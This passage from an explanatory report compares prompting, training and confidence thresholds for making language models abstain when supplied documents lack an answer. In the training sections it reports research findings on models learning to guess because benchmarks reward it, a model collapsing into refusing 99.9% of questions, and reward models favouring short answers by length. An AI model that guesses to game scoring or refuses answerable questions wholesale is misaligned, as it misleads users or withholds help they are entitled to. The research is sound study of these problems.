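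Hagar and colleagues credit NotebookLM's lower error rate to its retrieval and citations. Retrieval alone can't explain it, because ChatGPT also used retrieval and made errors as often as Gemini, which didn't use it. Citations are a plausible explanation, but the tools also differed in their models, in settings that users can't see, and presumably in their providers' instructions. The study compared only three tools, so it can't isolate the effect of any one of these differences.

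The FACTS scores don't show whether a grounding instruction helps, either. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 74.2% of the time on that benchmark, where every prompt had a grounding instruction, and 60% of its responses in the newsroom study, where none did, were free of errors. The instruction may not be the reason for the difference, because the two studies also used different questions, different standards for an error and different amounts of text. The FACTS documents average four pages, while the full newsroom collection came to about 923,000 tokens.

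Hagar and colleagues also conclude that the choice of tool matters more than how the user writes the prompt. Their evidence doesn't support this, since they varied how specific the question was but never added a grounding instruction. A better test would give one model the same files and questions under four conditions: with neither a grounding instruction nor required citations, with each alone, and with both. A developer could run this test easily because they control the whole prompt. Someone using a finished product can add or remove their own grounding instruction but can't change the provider's instructions.

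## Does training a model to abstain work better than telling it to?

An instruction in a prompt doesn't change the model itself. In learned abstention, a developer instead trains the model to abstain by adjusting its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. This training often has to undo the effects of earlier training that rewarded guessing.

### Why guessing pays

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model with probability p of being right averages p points by answering and 0 by abstaining, so guessing scores higher on average whenever the model has any chance of being right.

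Now suppose that abstaining earns r points. Answering still earns p on average, so it gives a higher expected score only when p is greater than r. If a model has a 30% chance of guessing the tenant's pet rule correctly, guessing is the better choice when abstaining earns nothing, but abstaining is better when it earns 0.5. A penalty for wrong answers also discourages guessing. If a wrong answer loses k points, answering earns p − k(1 − p) on average, which is more than r only when p > (r + k)/(1 + k). In Zong and colleagues' prompt, r was 0.4 and k was 1, which gives their threshold of 70%.

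These differences add up over a whole test. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One abstains on the other 40, while the other guesses and gets 10 of them right. If abstaining earns nothing, the abstaining model scores 60 and the guessing model scores 70, despite its 30 wrong answers. If each abstention earns 0.5 points, the abstaining model scores 80 and the guessing model still scores 70.

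Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most benchmarks give no credit for abstaining, so developers who optimise models for those benchmarks teach them to guess. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They want the main benchmarks to change their scoring, because a few extra tests for hallucination wouldn't outweigh the many that reward guessing.

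Kalai and colleagues trace other errors to pretraining, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has barely seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong before any further training. Giving the model a document that states the birthday should largely fix this. But a model that has learned to guess may still guess about whatever the document leaves out.

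Training a model to work from documents also requires a different definition of a correct answer. A developer who rewards every true answer will reward the model for correctly guessing that the tenant's landlord requires consent for pets, even though her lease doesn't mention them.

### Training on examples of doubt

Early work on training models to abstain used fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) noted in *R-Tuning* that ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to guess, because it supplies the right answer even to questions the model couldn't have answered. They first had the model answer all the training questions. They then added "I am sure" to the reference answer if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong, and trained the model on the result.

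The model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones better after R-Tuning than after ordinary fine-tuning in all six comparisons on subjects covered in training. On other subjects, R-Tuning did better in four of six.

R-Tuning trains a model to recognise which questions it can answer from memory, not to check its answers against a document. Like Setiawan's memory check, it could therefore lead the model to give an answer it remembers with high confidence instead of relying on the tenant's lease.

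### Rewarding a model for judging the evidence

In *GRACE*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge whether the supplied passages contain an answer. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several responses to each question, a program scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely.

They started with questions whose supporting passages were already known and collected other passages with several retrievers, including a keyword search, a search by meaning and a random selection. They included the supporting passages for half of the questions and replaced them with distracting passages for the other half. Many of the remaining passages looked relevant because they came from a real search, so the model couldn't identify unanswerable questions just by noticing that the passages were off topic.

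The program then scored each response in stages:

1. A response in the required format earned 0.5 points. Any other response earned nothing, and scoring stopped.
2. The model had to either quote evidence or indicate that the evidence was insufficient. The right choice earned 1 more point, and the wrong one ended the scoring.
3. If the model rightly chose to quote evidence, it earned further points for how closely its quotation and its answer matched the reference versions.

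A justified abstention therefore earned 1.5 points, while an answer that claimed support from insufficient passages earned only 0.5, even if it was true. The scheme still slightly favours answering. Suppose the passages are sufficient with probability s, and the third stage then adds c points on average. Quoting evidence earns an average of 0.5 + s(1 + c), and abstaining earns 0.5 + (1 − s). Quoting evidence therefore scores higher when s > 1/(2 + c), which is 40% if c is 0.5.

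GRACE's version of abstaining is looser than the one the tenant asked for. After indicating that the evidence is insufficient, the model may still answer from its own knowledge with a warning, and the program doesn't score that answer. The model might tell her that her lease doesn't mention pets but that landlords usually require consent. This breaks her rule to use only the lease, but she can see which part came from elsewhere.

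Zhao and colleagues compared GRACE with untrained models whose prompts included an instruction to abstain and three worked examples, one ending in "I don't know". They also fine-tuned models on the same questions, with a fixed reply for the unanswerable ones. The table shows results on questions about research papers (QASPER) and on HotpotQA, scored by another language model.

| Model and questions | Method | Answerable questions answered correctly | Unanswerable questions recognised |
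|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, research papers | Prompt only | 78.8% | 42.2% |
| | Fine-tuning | 62.3% | 67.3% |
| | GRACE | 74.3% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3 4B, HotpotQA | Prompt only | 89.5% | 60.8% |
| | Fine-tuning | 84.1% | 44.1% |
| | GRACE | 91.6% | 66.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, research papers | Prompt only | 70.6% | 30.7% |
| | Fine-tuning | 62.8% | 63.0% |
| | GRACE | 70.1% | 74.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | Prompt only | 27.4% | 89.2% |
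| | Fine-tuning | 87.5% | 50.5% |
| | GRACE | 88.9% | 44.6% |

On research papers, GRACE was clearly better than the prompt. With it, both models recognised far more unanswerable questions and lost few correct answers. Qwen's gain on HotpotQA is much less certain, since it amounts to 11 of 204 unanswerable questions and Zhao and colleagues trained each model only once. Fine-tuning did worse than the prompt on both measures on HotpotQA. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned models memorised the form of the replies without learning the reasoning behind them.

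A larger untrained model also came fairly close to GRACE. With the same kind of prompt, DeepSeek's chat model correctly answered 69% of the answerable questions in both sets. It recognised 72% of the unanswerable questions about research papers and 76% of those in HotpotQA.

### When rewards go wrong

Small changes to a reward can have large effects. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model that searches Wikipedia, often several times, before it answers. They first tried a fixed reward for abstaining. A reward of 0.05 should, in theory, make a model abstain only when its chance of being right is below 5%, but the model abstained on 99.9% of questions and got none right. Abstaining is far easier than searching, so the model probably learned to abstain before it learned to search well.

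The collapse didn't happen when they first fine-tuned the model on 5,000 example searches, but the fixed reward still led the model to lose many correct answers. Their method, AWA-RL, therefore varies the reward by question. They estimate the probability p that an earlier version of the model answers a question correctly, and set the basic reward for abstaining at 1 − p^γ. They call the exponent γ the "courage" factor. It lies between 0 and 1, and lower values encourage answering.

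Suppose γ is 0.2. If p is 30%, abstaining earns about 0.21 points, so answering scores higher. If p is 5%, abstaining earns about 0.45 points and scores higher than answering. Abstaining becomes the better choice when p falls below about 25%, compared with 50% when γ is 1. During training, the reward for abstaining falls when the model abstains more often than its earlier results would justify, and rises when it abstains less often.

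This table converts their average results on three sets of questions into counts per 1,000. All three versions began with the example searches.

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 552 | 436 | 12 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 488 | 273 | 239 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 529 | 279 | 192 |

AWA-RL prevented 157 wrong answers but lost 23 right ones, while the fixed reward prevented 163 and lost 64. This is a good result for AWA-RL, but these comparisons are all between trained models, so they don't show whether AWA-RL would beat a well-written prompt.

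Changing the reward for abstaining can also have little effect. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, tested TruthRL, a method that awards 1 point for a right answer and deducts 1 for a wrong one. They trained three versions, which earned −0.5, 0 and 0.5 points for abstaining. By the formula above, these versions should score more by answering than by abstaining when their confidence is above 25%, 50% and 75% respectively. Yet in eight of nine settings, the share of questions answered differed by less than five percentage points between the three versions. Training doesn't always produce the behaviour that earns the most points.

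Developers often use a second model, called a reward model, to score responses during training, and its scoring can be biased. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) built reward models from 100 questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia. Each question came with ten passages, which either included or left out the one that supported the answer. Abstaining ranked above any answer when that passage was missing, and below any attempt to answer when it was included. When it was included, further comparisons prioritised support from the passages, then correctness, then completeness.

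The reward model had to choose the better of two responses, so guessing would score 50%. Ministral 8B scored 59.3% before training and only 61.9% after training on the legal pairs. Abstentions tend to be much shorter than answers, and a model can learn to judge by length instead of quality. When Franzone and colleagues rewrote responses to be closer in length, the score rose to 81.8%. Adding general examples raised it to 84.9%.

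Some of this ability carried over to American law. The refined Ministral model improved from 54.2% to 70.4% on questions about housing statutes. Its gain on bar exam questions, from 56.4% to 60.7%, was within the margin of error. Two Qwen models gained less than three points on either test. These tests measured the choice between legal conclusions more than the decision to abstain. Franzone and colleagues didn't test whether the refined models write better-grounded answers, so we don't know whether refinement would help someone asking about a lease.

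### Trained models against well-prompted ones

Training a model to abstain is worth the effort only if the trained model beats one whose prompt already invites it to abstain. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) made this comparison in *Abstain-R1*, using Qwen2.5 3B. They fine-tuned the model on worked examples, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to abstain and to explain what information was missing.

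On answerable questions, the model gained 1 point for a right answer and lost 1 for abstaining. On unanswerable ones, it gained 0.3 for abstaining and another 0.7 if it correctly identified the problem. Without the penalty for needless abstention, the model abstained on 36.2% of answerable questions, compared with 20.4% in the final version.

Every model in the main test, whether or not it had been trained to abstain, was told to reply "I don't know" if a question was unanswerable. Liang and colleagues also tried adding five worked examples, four answerable and one unanswerable, to the untrained models' prompts. The gap is again the difference between the two abstention rates.

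| Model and method | Abstained, unanswerable | Abstained, answerable | Gap | Right answers, answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, instruction | 9.4% | 18.8% | −9.4 | 48.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, instruction and examples | 59.2% | 23.2% | 36.0 | 50.4% |
| Abstain-R1 (trained 3B) | 68.1% | 20.4% | 47.7 | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, instruction | 56.9% | 11.5% | 45.4 | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, instruction and examples | 66.2% | 15.0% | 51.2 | 70.8% |

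With the instruction alone, the small model abstained more often on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. Adding examples achieved most of the improvement in abstention that training did, but training also produced more right answers and fewer needless abstentions. With examples, the untrained 32B model chose when to abstain about as well as the trained 3B model and got far more answers right.

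Examples don't help every model, however. They slightly reduced how often Qwen2.5 7B abstained on unanswerable questions, from 47.2% to 45.9%.

Most of these questions weren't about supplied documents. On the reading comprehension questions, which are closer to the tenant's situation, training raised the 3B model's abstention rate from 2.5% to 76.0% when it should have abstained, and from 23.5% to 29.0% when it should have answered. DeepSeek-V3, which Liang and colleagues did not train to abstain, abstained 78.0% of the time when it should have and 15.5% of the time when it should have answered.

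### Whether the training carries over

A model trained on one kind of document may do less well on another. To test this, Zhao and colleagues took a model trained with GRACE on a different set of questions and tried it on HotpotQA. They report that it still beat an untrained model prompted with three examples, but their figures show the two doing about equally well. With the search method used in their main test, the trained model handled 78.0% of questions correctly, compared with 77.8% for the untrained one. The trained model was 0.8 points ahead with a keyword search and 1.4 points behind with a more elaborate search.

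Training also helped Abstain-R1 unevenly on questions from outside its training data. On questions about facts of varying obscurity, the share of questions it correctly declined rose from 35.8% to 60.6% of those it should have declined, while needless abstentions rose from 8.6% to 12.0%. But on unanswerable exam questions, its abstention rate barely changed, from 15.0% to 14.6%. A developer's results on public benchmarks may therefore overstate how much the training would help with someone's own contracts or medical letters.

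### More caution or better judgement?

Training can make a model answer less often without making it better at recognising when it should abstain. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, a Qwen3 4B model trained with another method, TrustAlign, recognised 96.6% of the unanswerable HotpotQA questions but correctly answered only 11.5% of the answerable ones.

A general increase in caution can't explain GRACE's results, though. Its training made Llama 3.1 8B much less cautious on HotpotQA and much better at recognising unanswerable questions about research papers.

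Abstain-R1 also seems to have become better at choosing when to abstain, especially in mathematics, the focus of its reinforcement learning. Its abstention rate on unanswerable mathematics questions rose from 6.4% to 68.6%, while needless abstentions fell from 4.5% to 0.4%. On general knowledge, its abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose from 20.5% to 58.5%, but needless abstentions also rose, from 21.5% to 39.0%, and the model gave fewer right answers. The gap between the two rates widened in all eight subject areas, but in five of them the model also declined more questions it should have answered.

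Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested the objection more directly by comparing TruthRL with the original model plus a separate confidence score that withheld doubtful answers. Both systems answered the same share of questions, so neither could look better just by abstaining more. The original model had got 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined wrong. The best confidence score they tried in this comparison, based on how well repeated answers agreed, did equally well at 84.6%.

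TruthRL still made fewer errors, but mainly because training had improved its answers. Training corrected more mistakes than it introduced, for a net gain of about five right answers per 100 questions answered. So training had taught the model when to abstain, but a separate score could serve that purpose without training. The models in this study answered from memory, so the result may not hold for questions about documents.

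### Training a model to know less

A more radical approach is to give the model less knowledge to fall back on. The models in *Knowledgeless Language Models* learned from text in which software had replaced most names of people, places and other entities with placeholders such as "PERSON184". The software makes the same replacements in the user's question and documents, then restores the names in the answer.

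This removed most of the models' factual recall. One model with 1.7 billion parameters answered 3.7% of factual questions correctly without a document, compared with 33.8% for an otherwise identical model trained on ordinary text. With the relevant text supplied, it scored 45.6%, compared with 38.9% for the ordinary model.

The researchers then gave similar models a Wikipedia search tool and told them to answer only from what it found, or abstain. On Natural Questions, the share of unsupported answers was 13.2% for the model trained without names and 21.5% for the ordinary one. The model trained without names also scored higher overall, so its lower share wasn't just the result of declining more questions.

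This approach would help less with the tenant's lease, because it removes facts tied to names but keeps numbers and general patterns. A model could still learn that tenants often have to give 60 days' notice. The models had at most three billion parameters and were trained on far less text than commercial models. A large model trained this way might answer well from files but poorly on everyday questions about people and places, which would make it hard to sell as a general assistant.

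### What users can choose

Few users could train a model this way themselves. Each GRACE training run took about 32 hours of processor time on specialised chips, and the method needs a set of questions with the supporting sentences already marked. It also needs access to the model's weights, which the developers of most commercial chatbots don't provide.

Users can still choose between models, and Wilcox and colleagues' test showed that the choice matters. But how often a model abstains on one kind of material is a poor guide to how often it will abstain on another. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the untrained Llama identified more unanswerable questions than the untrained Qwen on HotpotQA, but fewer on research papers.

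A person choosing a model would therefore do better to test a few on their own files, with perhaps ten questions that the files answer and ten that they don't. The unanswerable questions should sound as though the files might answer them, like the tenant's question about pets. This test is too small to separate models whose rates differ by a few points, but it could reveal one that almost never abstains or one that declines half the questions the files answer.

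Adding worked examples to the prompt is also much easier than training. In Liang and colleagues' pilot tests, one unanswerable example was enough to make models start abstaining, and combining it with four answerable ones gave the best balance. The tenant could write five short examples from another lease and save them with her instruction, then run the same twenty questions with and without them to see whether they help.

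## Can a confidence threshold keep errors below a chosen rate?

A developer can also filter a model's answers without changing the model. In selective prediction, the model answers every question, software gives each answer a confidence score, and the user sees only the answers whose score reaches a threshold. Under the right conditions, a threshold can keep the error rate below a level the developer chooses, whereas nobody can predict how much a prompt or a training run will change how often a model abstains.

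### When an answer is worth giving

The idea is decades older than language models. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best rule for a program that sorts patterns into classes and may decline to classify uncertain ones. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and c for declining. Answering then has a lower expected penalty than declining only when the program's best answer has a probability above 1 − c of being right. The arithmetic is the same as for the reward thresholds used in training. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), c is 0.2, so the program should answer only when that probability is above 80%.

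Chow's rule requires true probabilities, and *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns against using it when the confidence scores are only estimates. Suppose a program reports 85% confidence in answers that are right 60% of the time. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.2 for declining (c = 0.2), the program will give those answers at an average penalty of 0.4 each, twice the penalty for declining. The rule also requires realistic penalties, and few people could say how many times worse a wrong notice period is than no answer.

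*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes a method that lets the user pick an acceptable error rate instead of costs. The method only needs scores that rank answers by how likely they are to be right.

### Ten answers and three thresholds

Suppose a model answers ten questions about leases, and someone checks each answer against the lease. The scores and results are invented.

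| Confidence | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

Three thresholds give these results for coverage (the share of questions answered) and selective risk (the share of those answers that are wrong):

| Threshold | Answers given | Wrong answers | Coverage | Selective risk |
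|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3 | 0 | 30% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 6 | 1 | 60% | 17% |
| 0.50 | 9 | 3 | 90% | 33% |

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold. The smaller the area under the curve, the better the score ranks the answers. With ten answers, the area is roughly the average of the risks at 10% coverage, 20% coverage and so on, which is 0.19 in this example. A perfect ranking, with all six right answers first, would give 0.11, and a random ranking would average 0.40, the model's overall error rate.

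A developer can set the risk and look for the highest coverage, or set the coverage and look for the lowest risk. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) defines both problems. Raising the threshold doesn't always lower the risk. Moving it from 0.80 to 0.85 removes a right answer but keeps the mistake made with 0.88 confidence, so the risk rises from one in five to one in four.

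### How a threshold gets a guarantee

All three answers that met the 0.90 threshold were right, but that is little evidence of a low error rate. A system that was wrong 63% of the time would get three in a row right about 5% of the time. To rule out an error rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, a developer who had fixed the threshold beforehand would need 59 answers without a mistake.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure uses this kind of calculation. It starts with calibration questions, whose right answers are known. For a given threshold, the software counts the answers given and the errors among them, then calculates the highest error rate that could plausibly have produced so few errors. If that bound is below the target, the software tries a lower threshold to answer more questions. Otherwise it tries a higher one. Each try adds another chance that the bound is too low by luck, so the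 procedure divides the allowed chance of failure among the tries.

The method was tested on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, which the network classified correctly 93.5% of the time. The target was an error rate of at most 1%, with 99.9% confidence, and about 5,000 labelled pictures were used to set the threshold. On new pictures, the system answered 78.6% of the time, and 0.92% of those answers were wrong.

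The bound holds only if future questions come from the same source as the calibration questions. A threshold set with questions about deposits and notice periods is not guaranteed to keep errors below the chosen rate once tenants ask about subletting.

### Conformal abstention

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, brought such guarantees to language models. They used conformal prediction, a family of methods that derive guarantees from calibration examples without assuming anything about how the model works. One version of their method has six steps:

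1. Collect n calibration questions with reference answers.
2. Have the model answer each question once in its most likely wording and ten more times with some randomness.
3. Have the model judge how many of the ten extra answers agree with the first. This number is the confidence score.
4. For each possible threshold, count the calibration questions that the system would answer wrongly. Call this number w.
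5. Choose the lowest threshold for which (w + 1)/(n + 1) is no higher than the target error rate.
6. Answer a new question only if its score reaches that threshold.

With 99 calibration questions and a target of 5%, the threshold may let through at most four wrong answers. One more error is added to the count in case the system gets the next question wrong, which makes five out of 100. With fewer than 19 calibration questions, that added error alone exceeds 5%, so no threshold can meet the target, even if the model makes no mistakes.

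The researchers tested Gemini Pro, with a target error rate of 10%, on puzzles that describe where a person was during the day and ask when that person could have gone somewhere else. With 3,200 calibration questions, the system abstained on 11.2% of new questions and answered 6.5% wrongly. With only 15, a 10% target allows no errors on the calibration questions, and the system abstained on 58.3% of new questions. Another language-model prompt marked the answers, and the researchers estimated that its mistakes could make the true error rate up to five percentage points higher than the measured rate.

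The target limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declines. If a system answers 20 of 100 questions and gets 5 wrong, it meets a 5% target although a quarter of its answers are wrong. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues chose this measure over selective risk, the share of answered questions that are wrong, because their proof requires a measure that never rises when the threshold rises. The choice made little difference in the puzzle test, where an error rate of 6.5% over all questions was about 7.3% over those answered. When a system abstains often, a user should also ask for the selective risk.

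### Removing claims from a long answer

Withholding a whole summary because of one doubtful sentence would waste the rest. The method of Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, removes only the doubtful claims:

1. Split each calibration answer into separate claims, score them, and check each one against a reference.
2. For each answer, find the lowest threshold from which upwards every remaining claim is supported.
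3. Sort these thresholds from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the share of answers allowed to fail. With 99 answers and α at 10%, that is the 90th.
4. Remove every claim in a new answer that scores below this threshold.

With GPT-4, the share of biographies without a false claim rose from 30% to 80%, and the method kept most of the claims. But it judges claims one at a time, so it could keep the statement that a tenant needs $2,700 to move in and delete the rent the model used to calculate that amount. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method so that the remaining claims must also make sense together.

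The GPT-4 test had no supplied documents. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) applied the method to answers based on passages that software had retrieved in up to three rounds. Without filtering, 56–76% of responses were fully supported, depending on the model and question set. Filtering with a 95% target raised this to 96–97%. But an empty response counts as fully supported, and only 10–51% of responses had any claims left.

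The responses that weren't left empty were much less reliable than the target suggests. In every setting, between 2.8% and 4.2% of all responses still contained an unsupported claim. Empty responses can't contain one, so where only 9.7% of responses had any content, between 29% and 43% of those must have contained an unsupported claim. A "95% factuality" label on such a product would badly mislead users.

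The small calibration sets account for some of the lost content. Each had only 30 questions, so with a 95% target the formula picks the highest of the 30 thresholds, and a single difficult response determines how much the system deletes from all the others. A larger set would help, but probably not enough. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models reference texts that were meant to be sufficient and also found many empty answers at high targets. The guarantee failed when new questions differed from the calibration questions or when the researchers added distracting material. They also point out that filtering can't improve an answer, because it only removes claims.

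### An average over questions

A 95% target applies to the average across all questions, not to each answer. Suppose 80% of tenants' questions are about deposits and the system gets 1% of them wrong, while the other 20% are about pets and it gets 21% of those wrong. The overall error rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%, so the system meets its target. But a tenant who asks about her cat has about a one in five chance of getting a wrong answer, and she can't tell that from the overall rate.

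The basic conformal guarantee also holds only on average across possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too low, and the developer won't know. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues describe stricter versions that limit the chance of this happening, as Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure does.

### Where the score comes from

The guarantee holds even with a weak score, but the system has to withhold many good answers to catch the bad ones. The easiest score to get is the model's own statement, such as "90% confident". Another comes from the probabilities that the model assigns to the words it writes. *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA* (2026) reports that, on 2,860 questions a model answered from memory, the average confidence from one such score exceeded accuracy by 57.5 percentage points. The score did rank the answers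 to some extent, since accuracy rose from 1.0% in the least confident tenth to 24.1% in the most confident tenth. But if a threshold had kept only the top tenth, about three-quarters of the answers it kept would have been wrong.

Word probabilities also depend on how long an answer is. In the puzzle test, where answers were often long, a system that used word probabilities abstained on 21.9% of questions, about twice as often as the system that counted agreeing answers. On short trivia answers, the two systems did about equally well.

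Semantic entropy is a more refined measure of agreement. Software samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes −Σ p log p, where p is each group's share of the total probability. "Thirty days" and "30 days" fall into the same group, so a difference in wording doesn't raise the entropy. Suppose a model answers a question about a notice period ten times, and each answer counts equally. If all ten mean 30 days, the entropy is 0. If eight mean 30 days and two mean 60, it is 0.50, and if they split evenly, it is 0.69.

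No measure of agreement between repeated answers can catch a mistake that the model makes every time. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested one such measure, semantic entropy, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Semantic entropy reached an AUC of 0.58. AUC is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. Small programs that read the model's internal activity reached 0.77–0.92.

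In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used an internal signal of this kind to stop a model partway through answers that were likely to be wrong. Phi-3 answered 16% of hard mathematics problems correctly. When the system abstained on 90% of the problems, 64% of its remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for the other methods tested. These problems came without documents, and users of commercial chatbots can't read the model's internal activity.

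Confidence scores can also disagree with each other. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen2.5 14B's stated confidence rose with its word probabilities in 15 of 16 settings, but it was more weakly related to an entropy-based score, and the relation was often the reverse of what was expected. So a threshold that works for one score can't be carried over to another.

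### Judging the context separately

These scores all describe the model's confidence in its answer. Joren and colleagues added a separate judgement of whether the context was sufficient to answer the question. Their definition lets a model combine facts but not invent the link between them. For example, a passage that says Bob's mother was born in New York doesn't establish where Bob was born. The passage would be sufficient if it also said that all her children were born there.

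Joren and colleagues labelled 115 difficult cases by hand and tested whether software could reproduce the labels. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched 93% of them without needing the right answer. A program that checked whether the passages supported the known answer matched 83%. With 115 cases, Gemini's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 87% to 96%.

Joren and colleagues then used the rater to sort questions from three public collections. In MuSiQue, one of these collections, 55.4% of the questions came with insufficient context. They concluded that models given insufficient context tend to hallucinate more often than they abstain, especially when a question requires several linked facts. Their results on the hand-labelled cases look different. The table counts each model's responses to the 52 cases with insufficient context.

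| Model | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 26 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 32 | 8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 28 | 19 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4 | 38 | 10 |
| Gemma 27B | 5 | 29 | 18 |

Every model abstained more often than it gave a wrong answer. The two sets of questions came largely from different collections, so the main finding probably reflects the kinds of questions in the larger set as well as the models. Wrong answers were still common in both sets, and some occurred even when the context was sufficient.

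To reduce errors, Joren and colleagues combined the model's estimate of its own chance of being right with a yes-or-no sufficiency label from a cheaper rater. They used logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to turn the two signals into one score, and set a threshold on that score to decide which answers to give. At the same coverage, the combined score raised the share of given answers that were right by 2–10% in many cases. It made no difference for Gemma on MuSiQue, perhaps because Gemma got only 18.4% of those questions right.

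The researchers considered a simpler rule, to abstain whenever the context is insufficient, but rejected it because models often answer such questions correctly anyway. That rule would suit the tenant better, since an answer that her lease doesn't support breaks her instruction even when it is true. It would still depend on the rater's accuracy, and the cheaper rater splits long files into pieces and labels the context sufficient only if at least one piece is sufficient by itself. If the deposit is in one piece and the rent in another, it could wrongly label the lease insufficient for working out the cost of moving in.

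### Why scores can fail when documents are supplied

Supplying a document tends to make a model's answers more uniform, whether or not the document helps. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, sampled ten answers to each question from two 7-billion-parameter models. One of their scores roughly counts how many different answers the model gave. For Mistral, on questions about little-known people and things, it averaged 4.18 with no document and 1.08 with either a relevant or an irrelevant one, so a threshold on this score couldn't have separated answers given with a relevant document from those given with an irrelevant one.

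Repeated refusals might explain part of this. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) notes that a model trained to decline gives very uniform refusals, which an entropy measure can't distinguish from confident right answers. But refusals can't explain everything. When a retrieved passage led Llama 2 to replace a right answer with a wrong one, the uncertainty score should have risen, but it fell from 2.56 to 1.41.

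The wording of an answer can distort a score too. In an example from *Evaluating the Utility of Grounding Documents with Reference-Free LLM-based Metrics* (2026), a model answered a question correctly when given the right passage and incorrectly when given one that lacked the answer. The wrong answer looked more certain, with a lower average entropy (0.466 against 0.569), because it repeated part of the question, and repeated words are easy to predict.

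Soudani and colleagues got better results by adjusting each score according to whether a separate fact-checking program judged that the passage supported the answer. For Llama 2, the AUC of semantic entropy rose from 0.67 to 0.76 on Natural Questions and from 0.64 to 0.72 on the little-known subjects. Their models are old and small, so the figures may not hold for current ones. Most of the gain came from the support check, which suggests that a document tool should check answers directly against the document and not rely on the model's confidence alone.

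### Truth or grounding

Even with that adjustment, Soudani and colleagues counted an answer as right if it matched the reference answer, and they assumed the documents were accurate. Their score therefore estimates whether an answer is correct, using its grounding in the documents as evidence.

In *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) distinguish whether the documents support a claim from whether the claim is true. Their method, FRANQ, estimates the probability f that the documents support the claim, the probability a that the claim is true if they do, and the probability b that it is true if they don't. It then estimates the overall probability that the claim is true as f × a + (1 − f) × b.

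Suppose a model tells the tenant that pets require the landlord's consent, which her lease doesn't mention. As invented values, take f = 0.1, a = 0.9, and b = 0.8 because such clauses are common. The combined score is 0.81, so a threshold of 0.8 would let the claim through. Fadeeva and colleagues intend this result, since they argue that a true statement from outside the documents isn't a hallucination. A user who wants only grounded claims needs a threshold on f alone, which would stop this claim.

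The calibration labels matter even more than the score, because they determine which errors the guarantee covers. The threshold limits false answers if the developer checks the calibration answers against the facts, or ungrounded answers if the developer checks them against the documents, whatever score is used. Mohri and Hashimoto's proof allows either kind of label. In Rehman and Yeh's test, the language model that labelled the claims saw both the retrieved passages and the reference answer, so "supported" could mean supported by either one.

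### A prompt or a threshold

The tenant can type her instruction in seconds and needs no labelled answers, but she gets no bound on how often the model will break the instruction. Testing it on a few questions won't give her a useful bound, since even 20 right answers in a row are compatible with an error rate of nearly 14%.

A letting agency that answers thousands of similar questions a year, by contrast, could check several hundred answers against the leases, choose a confidence score and set a threshold with a known error rate. It could also keep the grounding instruction in its prompt if it calibrated the threshold with that instruction in place. It would have to recalibrate after changing the model, the prompt or the search software, and whenever tenants began to ask different questions.

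The tenant has one lease and perhaps a dozen questions. To label the answers, she would have to look each one up in the lease, which is the work she wanted the model to do.

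## What do untrained people get wrong when they specify rules for a computer?

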